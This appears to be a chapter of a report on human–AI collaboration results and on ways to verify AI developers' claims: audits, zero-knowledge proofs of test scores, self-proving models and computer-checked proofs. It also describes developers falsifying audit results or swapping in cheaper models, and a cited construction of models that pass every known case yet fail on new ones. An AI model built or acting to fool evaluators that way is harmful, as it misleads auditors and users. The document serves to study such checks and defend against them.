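Results vary so much between experiments that it is useful to average many of them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it divides each difference in performance by its standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

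| People with AI, compared with | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks that involve a decision | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

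AI usually helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Studies often report only whether AI helped people. The Swedish screening trial, for example, compared radiologists with and without AI and had no AI-only group.

The result reversed when people were better at the task than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with research that used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. This is probably because people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong.

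The result for creative tasks, such as writing text or making images, is much less certain. It comes from only 34 of the 370 comparisons, and its confidence interval includes zero. Still, the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant.

If this pattern holds, human checks could increasingly make decisions worse as models overtake people. But in nearly all the experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the whole decision. Other ways of dividing the work might do better.

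### Explanations, confidence scores and feedback

Designers often try to prevent misplaced trust by showing the AI's confidence or explaining its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average. Warnings may not work either. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after researchers told them that the system was unreliable.

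Berger, Burton and colleagues think these remedies failed partly because most participants never had a chance to learn (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, 2026). They found that only ten of the 74 papers in Vaccaro's analysis included conditions in which participants found out the right answer after each case. A typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

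When people received both explanations and feedback, they and the AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations. When they received explanations without feedback, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. An explanation can make a wrong answer persuasive, but feedback lets people learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes.

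The evidence that feedback helps is still weak. Only 24 results came from people who had both explanations and feedback, and the interval for their advantage, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that randomly assign feedback.

Feedback is also hard to provide where it would matter most, because radiologists and judges often learn the outcome of a case years later or never. Practicing on old cases with known outcomes would give them quicker feedback, but only about the version of the model they practiced with.

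### Letting AI decide when it is sure

A designer can choose which cases people see instead of teaching them when to trust a model. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a way to make that choice from data on how people respond to AI, and tested it on fact-checking. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates. Then 1,501 people saw the calibrated probabilities and judged 30 statements each. They could also search the web.

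Let x be the probability that a statement is true according to the AI, and V(x) the share of such statements that people judge correctly after seeing x. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability x when it answers "true" and 1 − x when it answers "false", and it picks the likelier answer. So the AI should decide alone whenever

$$\max(x,\,1-x) > V(x)$$

These are some of the estimates:

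| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI right alone | People right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People added something when the AI was unsure and got in the way when it was confident. The best policy was to give them only the statements with a probability between 33% and 69%. Agarwal and colleagues then tested this and other policies on about 2,000 new participants:

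| Who decides | Right |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% |
| People, who see the AI's probability for every statement | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when sure, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when sure, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

The last two results are statistically indistinguishable. Almost all the benefit came from dividing the statements between people and AI, rather than from having both work on the same one. Showing people the AI's probability was still clearly better than hiding it, which matters where the law or public opinion requires a person to make every decision. Showing one of three levels, like a traffic light, worked just as well as showing the exact figure.

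The participants' main mistake was overconfidence in their own judgment. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the participants' slight tendency to underweight the AI would have added only 0.1. Earlier research found that professional radiologists, by contrast, judged their own ability well but gave AI too little weight. A remedy that works for one group of users may therefore do little for another. Participants in the Agarwal study also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated certainly true than on one it rated 50% likely to be true.

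In August 2026 the researchers updated their calculations for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, with web search. Alone, it classified 86.4% of statements correctly. The researchers predicted that people who saw its probabilities would classify 83.0% correctly, and that the best division of labour, with people deciding 14% of the statements, would reach 86.7%. These predictions assume that people would respond to a given probability from Sol as they did to the same one from GPT-4o in 2024. If so, Vaccaro's finding still applies to newer models, and having a person review every answer from Sol would reduce accuracy.

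Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that the answer key was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them.

Selective automation depends on the AI's confidence staying calibrated. If new kinds of cases made the AI overconfident, it would decide more of them wrongly without anyone checking. An organisation can guard against this by sending people a random sample of the cases the AI would normally decide.

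### Testing the model and its users together

A model's accuracy when it works alone doesn't determine how accurate its users will be. That also depends on how they respond to its right and wrong answers:

$$\text{user's accuracy} = pa + (1-p)b$$

Suppose one AI product is right in 90% of cases but presents every answer with the same confidence, so its users are right in 80% of the cases it gets right and 20% of the cases it gets wrong. Overall, they are right 74% of the time. Another product is right in only 85% of cases but shows which answers are uncertain, so its users are right in 90% of the cases it gets right and 50% of the cases it gets wrong. Overall, they are right 84% of the time. A hospital that compared only the products' own accuracy would buy the first, although its doctors would be right more often with the second.

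Measuring b takes many cases if the model is good, because a product that errs 3% of the time gives only about 300 wrong answers in 10,000 cases. Researchers can measure it much faster by planting errors, as Dratsch and colleagues did, though they should use old scans so that no patient is harmed. Planting errors also shows whether trust is warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because it changes only the model's reliability.

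Outsiders can run some of these tests without a company's help. Bean and colleagues needed only access to the models, a set of scenarios with agreed answers, and members of the public, whom they paid £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. The same design would work for legal or financial advice. It has to include a control group without the chatbot, which is how Bean and colleagues found that people did better with a search engine.

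## Proofs that can replace trust in the model or its maker

Bean and colleagues could test chatbots without the companies' help because anyone can use the models and ten scenarios were enough to reveal a large effect. But measuring a small error rate takes thousands of cases, and often only the maker can afford to run and score that many. An outsider then has to decide whether to believe the maker's results. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have been developing ways to check a claim without trusting whoever makes it.

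### Interactive proofs

The basic tool is the interactive proof. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) describes it as an exchange in which a powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier questions the prover before accepting or rejecting the claim.

Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them to her again. If the colours differ, she can always tell him whether he swapped them. If they don't, she can only guess, and her chance of being right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. If she keeps answering correctly, he can become almost certain that the colours differ without seeing the difference himself.

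A good protocol is complete, meaning that an honest prover with a true claim nearly always succeeds, and sound, meaning that no prover, however clever, has more than a small chance of getting a false claim accepted. Soundness here depends on the coin, because a friend who could predict his swaps of the balls could fool him every time.

### Spot-checking a developer's results

Couteau and colleagues apply this idea to error rates. In the simplest protocol they discuss, the developer is the prover and an auditor is the verifier:

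1. The developer claims an error rate, such as 3%.
2. The auditor draws test cases and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer runs the model on all of them and returns a result, right or wrong, for each.
4. The auditor checks that the results average about 3%. She then picks a few cases at random, runs and scores them herself, and compares.

Suppose the model's true error rate is 4%, so it makes about 72 errors on 1,800 cases. To report only 54 errors, a rate of 3%, the developer has to mark 18 wrong answers as right, which makes 1% of its results false. If an auditor checks 300 results at random, each check has a 1% chance of hitting a false one, and the chance that all 300 miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor therefore catches the developer about 95% of the time. If the developer falsified only 0.5% of the results, it would escape about 22% of the time, but it would lower the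 reported error rate by only half a percentage point.

In general, catching a discrepancy of size g takes about 3/g checks. An auditor working alone would have to evaluate enough cases to measure the rate herself, and that number grows in proportion to 1/g². These are the approximate numbers for an error rate of 5% and 95% confidence:

| Precision (g) | Cases to draw | Cases the auditor evaluates |
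|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 460 | 150 |
| 1 point | 1,800 | 300 |
| 0.5 points | 7,300 | 600 |
| 0.1 points | 182,000 | 3,000 |

(Chance and false results can each shift the rate by the stated precision, so a claim that passes could be wrong by about twice as much.)

The auditor can evaluate fewer cases but must still collect just as many. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can reduce the number of fresh real-world cases below the order of 1/g², unless the rate is close to 0% or 100%. Even if the developer reports every result truthfully, a small sample can contain unusually easy cases by chance. To find out whether a product misses 4% or 5% of brain bleeds, an auditor would still have to collect about 78,000 scans like Stockholm's.

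#### What the auditor has to assume

The protocol works only if the auditor's cases represent the cases the model will be used on. If she draws them from one hospital, the result applies only to that hospital.

The developer and the auditor also have to score answers in nearly the same way. If they honestly disagree about 1% of cases, 300 checks will turn up at least one mismatch 95% of the time, so an auditor who tolerated none would usually reject an honest developer. Couteau and colleagues give a version that tolerates some mismatches, but it works only if g is more than twice the average disagreement. With 1% disagreement, the auditor can't verify a claim to within two percentage points or less, and verifying it to within three would take roughly nine times as many checks as with perfect agreement. This is a serious limitation wherever experts often disagree, as the radiologists did about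 some chest X-rays.

The model must not change during the audit. Otherwise, its developer could adjust it after seeing the test cases so that it does well on those cases alone.

#### Generated test cases

If a public program generates the cases, the auditor no longer has to collect them. The developer fixes the model, and a later lottery draw determines which cases the program produces. The developer evaluates all the cases once, and any number of auditors can each check the results with about 3/g evaluations of their own.

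The result then applies only to generated cases. If no type of case is more than one percentage point too common or too rare among them, the overall error rate can be wrong by at most one point. But the error rate for a group that makes up 5% of the generated cases can be wrong by up to 50 points, according to a formula in the paper. That is the worst case, but generators tend to represent small groups poorly, and an overall error rate already hides those groups' errors.

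### Two competitors and a judge

An auditor needs to do even less work if two developers are competing for her approval. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) consider an auditor who has to choose the better of two models when finding out the truth is expensive. Their example is models that predict how proteins interact, where checking one prediction can require making the proteins and imaging them with an electron microscope.

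In the simplest version, the judge draws 1,000 cases and asks both developers to report what each model predicts and what the true answer is. If the developers agree on everything, she picks the model with fewer errors. If they disagree, she checks one disputed value herself. Suppose the first developer reports that two proteins bind and the second reports that they don't. One experiment shows who is wrong, and the judge then uses only the other developer's reports. She runs one experiment instead of 1,000, although the developers still have to run theirs.

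This works because the method assumes at least one developer is honest throughout. If both report the same false value, nobody disputes it and the judge never checks it. Two companies might do this without conspiring, for example by relying on the same faulty database. Canetti and colleagues argue that the method often seems to work even if both sides are selfish, as long as their interests are opposed. A consumer group or a sceptical scientist could also take the second developer's place. In this simple version, one of the candidates could be a set of recorded human decisions instead of a program.

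Very accurate models are harder to compare. If one errs on 10 cases in a million and the other on 20, a random sample of 1,000 cases will probably contain no error by either. Canetti and colleagues therefore designed a protocol in which the developers help the judge draw cases at random from those on which the models disagree. She can detect any attempt by one of them to skew the selection. When all inputs are equally likely and answers are simply right or wrong, the chosen model's error rate very probably exceeds the better model's by no more than a small margin, which the judge can set. For other kinds of input and error, the guarantee is weaker, and the chosen model's average error may be up to just over three times the better model's.

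The judge still checks only one fact, but the developers' work can become impossible. If they know nothing useful about the models in advance, they may have to go through every possible input. A model with 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ possible inputs. Canetti and colleagues show that no general method can avoid this, so the high-precision version is mostly of theoretical interest for now.

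### Proving a score without revealing the model

Both methods assume that the model stays fixed and that the auditor can run it. Companies often keep their models secret, and someone who sends questions to a company's server can't tell which model produces the answers. The Stockholm researchers couldn't tell either, because the makers ran the models on the scans and returned the outputs.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, use one to certify a language model's test score:

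1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as the probability that the model gives to the correct text, and which scores would be acceptable.
2. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: outsiders can't read the weights, but the developer can't change them without detection.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts.
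4. The developer runs the model on them and publishes the score, with a proof that the committed weights produce it.
5. The auditor checks the proof.

Because the developer has to commit first, it can't adjust the model to suit the auditor's texts.

#### How a short check can cover a long calculation

A language model's calculations are mostly very long sums, and a method called the sumcheck protocol lets the auditor check such a sum without adding it up. Suppose four secret numbers are 2, 5, 3 and 9. They add up to 19, but the developer claims the total is 20.

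The developer has committed to the four numbers as the formula h(x, y) = 2 + x + 3y + 3xy, which gives 2, 5, 3 and 9 at (x, y) = (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The auditor asks for h(x, 0) + h(x, 1) as a formula in x alone. The true answer is 7 + 5x, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 7 and 12, which add up to 19 and would expose the developer's claimed total of 20 as false. So the developer has to send a false formula whose values add up to 20, such as 8 + 4x.

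The auditor picks a random number for x, say 10. The false formula gives 48, while the true one gives 57. The two agree only at x = 1, and real systems choose from about 10⁷⁶ numbers, so there is essentially no chance that the auditor picks a number where they agree. The developer then has to defend 48 with another false formula, this time in y, and the auditor picks a random number for y too. That leaves a claim about a single value of h, which the auditor can check against the commitment.

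Each round removes one variable, so four numbers take two rounds and a billion take 30. Liang and colleagues calculate that a false score has about a one in 10³⁸ chance of passing, assuming the underlying cryptography is sound. A large enough mathematical advance could weaken that assumption.

#### What the proofs cost

A proof is quick to check but slow to produce. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) measured an earlier proof system on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The model took 0.095 seconds to process 64 tokens, and producing the proof took 147.7 seconds, over 1,500 times as long. They made proof production up to 6.84 times faster by splitting the proof into parts that different processors can work on at once.

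Liang and colleagues report these times for a text of 512 tokens on one graphics processor:

| Model size | Producing the proof | Checking it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds | Under half a second |
| 13 billion weights | 131 seconds | Under half a second |

At the second rate, certifying a test of 3,000 such texts would take one processor about four and a half days, which a company could easily afford. But these figures are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial data, so a complete proof of a real test may take longer. The leading companies' models are also much larger than 13 billion weights. The proof covers a copy of the model whose weights have been rounded to whole-number form, and this copy may behave slightly differently from the original.

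#### Linking the test to the product

A certified score helps a customer only if the company also uses the certified model to answer her questions. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed attaching a fingerprint of the weights to both the test score and the later answers. A customer can then ask for a proof that a particular answer came from the model with that fingerprint.

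Proving every answer would be slow, so South and colleagues suggest giving the answer at once and proving it later, or proving only answers that customers challenge. Random challenges work like an auditor's spot checks. If a company secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its answers, 300 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of exposing it.

This would help with claim B, which is about the version in use. An outsider usually can't tell when a company has updated its model, but an update changes the weights and therefore the fingerprint. A hospital could refuse to rely on a product whose fingerprint didn't match the one in the published trial. The fingerprint wouldn't show whether the new version was better or worse, so somebody would still have to test it.

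### What a proved score leaves open

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was done correctly, but disputes are often about other things, such as the definitions used, which the proof doesn't check. A proof would presumably have confirmed the AUROC that Epic reported for its first sepsis model, even though the Michigan researchers found a much lower one, partly because they defined sepsis differently.

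The same goes for wrong labels and unrepresentative patients. Committing to the model first stops the developer from adapting it to the test, but the model may already have learned the answers if the auditor reuses old questions. A developer could also have many versions certified and publish only the best score, unless somebody keeps a public register of commitments. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a guarantee that a model is safe or fit for a particular use.

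Inspecting the model wouldn't necessarily help either. *Spoofing Generalization* (Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, 2022) shows that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, someone could build a model that gets every known case right but does no better than chance on new ones. Under those assumptions, nobody could feasibly tell this model from a perfect one without fresh cases.

The spot check and the zero-knowledge proof therefore complement each other. With enough fresh cases, the spot check supports a conclusion about the model's error rate, but only if the model stays fixed, which a commitment can guarantee. Couteau and colleagues consider connecting the two approaches one of the most important directions for future work. Even together, they would establish only an average error rate. A patient could learn that the model errs on about 3% of cases, but not whether it errs on hers.

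### Answers that come with a proof

For some questions, a model can prove that its answer is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls a model self-proving if it usually gives a right answer along with a proof that a fixed checker accepts. People write the checker, an ordinary program that doesn't learn. Except perhaps with a tiny probability, it must reject any wrong answer, no matter what evidence comes with it or which model or person produced it.

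Their example is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. As proof, it supplies the numbers −1 and 3. The checker then confirms two things:

- 6 divides both 84 and 30.
- 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3, which is 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. An answer of 12 would have failed the first check, because 12 doesn't divide 30. An answer of 3 would have failed the second, whatever numbers the model supplied, because adding multiples of 84 and 30 always gives a multiple of 6.

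Amit and colleagues trained a small language model to do this for numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

| Model's output | Pairs | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, valid proof | 960 | Accepts |
| Right answer, no valid proof | 26 | Rejects |
| Wrong answer | 14 | Rejects |

Someone who uses only the accepted answers makes no errors, although the model errs 1.4% of the time. However, she gets no usable answer for 40 pairs. If the model answered only one pair in ten correctly, she would get fewer usable answers, but they would all still be right. She doesn't need to know the model's error rate, who made it or whether it has changed. She would not have this guarantee if a second language model checked the answers, because it could accept a wrong one.

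Learning to prove answers was harder than learning to give them. A model trained on answers alone was right 99.8% of the time. When Amit and colleagues trained a model on answers with proofs, it proved only 60.3% of its answers. This rose to 78.3% when they also rewarded the model for proofs the checker accepted, and to 96% when they instead showed it some of the intermediate steps during training.

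Nobody needs a language model to find a greatest common divisor, because a method more than 2,000 years old does it perfectly. That method can supply the same proof, and *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) uses it to illustrate how conventional programs can produce evidence for their outputs. The framework also includes formal proofs that the checkers are correct. Such evidence is much more valuable when the only known way to find an answer is a model that nobody fully understands, as has now happened in mathematics.

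### Computer-checked mathematics

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs in complete detail. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier steps and the accepted axioms. Amit and colleagues point out that models that write such proofs are a kind of self-proving model, with the kernel as the verifier.

In 2026 AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of some of the most famous results in mathematics:

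| Theorem | What it states | Earlier human proof |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | No positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number above 2 | Yes, from the 1990s |
| Classification of finite simple groups | A complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetries | Yes, about 15,000 pages |
| VP ≠ VNP | No short sequence of additions and multiplications computes a quantity called the permanent of a large table of numbers | None |

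Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that one of the company's researchers directed dozens of AI agents for 11 days on Fermat's Last Theorem. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the classification took dozens of agents 24 days under the direction of the company's staff. Their work also exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, but they were found only when a computer checked the whole argument.

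VP ≠ VNP is the clearest case, because mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the late 1970s and had no proof to compare with the AI's. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs in November 2026, both with versions for Lean. Nobody outside the companies knows how many failed attempts came first, but the accepted proofs would be no less certain if the models had written 1,000 false proofs for each correct one.

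An accepted proof settles claim C, that a particular answer is right, without any evidence for claims A or B. Anyone with the proof files and a suitable computer can repeat the check, and the companies can't influence the result. But the proof doesn't show how reliable the model is at anything else. The same model might still get the date of a battle wrong or fail to prove the next theorem.

#### What mathematicians still have to trust

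The kernel could contain a mistake that makes it accept a false step, but it is small enough for experts to study closely. Other people can also write their own checkers and run the same proof through them, so a false theorem would have to get past several independent programs.

It is harder to ensure that the formal statement matches what people mean by it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) mentions this problem with systems that translate informal proofs into formal ones. Suppose a system formalized Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that the equation has no solution for *some* n above 2, instead of for every n. That claim follows from the case n = 3, which mathematicians settled centuries ago. Lean would rightly accept the proof, but a reader who saw only that it was accepted would think the full theorem had been proved.

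People therefore still have to read the statement, but that is much less work than reading the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and uses only basic arithmetic. The statement of the classification is harder to check because it depends on definitions of all the groups on the list, and an error in one definition could change what the theorem means. For VP ≠ VNP, mathematicians can also compare the formal statements that the two companies used.

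### Why a diagnosis or a drive has no such checker

Zhang and colleagues explain that a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies. For example, multiplying two large tables of numbers is slow, but a quick random test exposes a wrong result at least half the time. Ten such tests would all miss the error less than once in 1,000 times.

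Nobody knows of a test like that for a brain scan. Suppose a model reports no bleed and a doctor asks it to justify this. It can point to normal-looking tissue, but it could do the same if it had missed a small bleed elsewhere. Asking might help her spot the mistake, but she can't quantify the chance. Unlike a mathematical proof, which contains everything needed to settle the theorem, a scan may not contain the evidence needed to settle the diagnosis.

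People make mistakes even when carrying out good checks. Zhang and colleagues point out that each extra check guards against false claims but also adds a chance of rejecting a true one. If a reader has to confirm 30 steps and wrongly rejects 2% of correct ones, she will reject a correct argument about 45% of the time. The kernel can check millions of steps without making errors from fatigue.

When no checker exists, it may be possible to train one. Hammond and Adam-Day consider tasks such as judging whether a program does what its user asked for, when writing a formal specification of the request is impractical. They train the verifier on labelled examples. But a trained verifier also makes errors, and somebody has to measure how often on representative cases with reliable labels, so the statistical problems return.

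Driving has the same difficulty, because no formula defines safe driving and nobody can prove what a pedestrian will do next. Engineers can prove narrower statements about a car's software. They might prove that it never drives past an object it has identified as a school bus with active signals. Such a proof would not have stopped the Waymo in Austin from passing the school bus in January 2026, because it would not have covered the remote worker's wrong answer.
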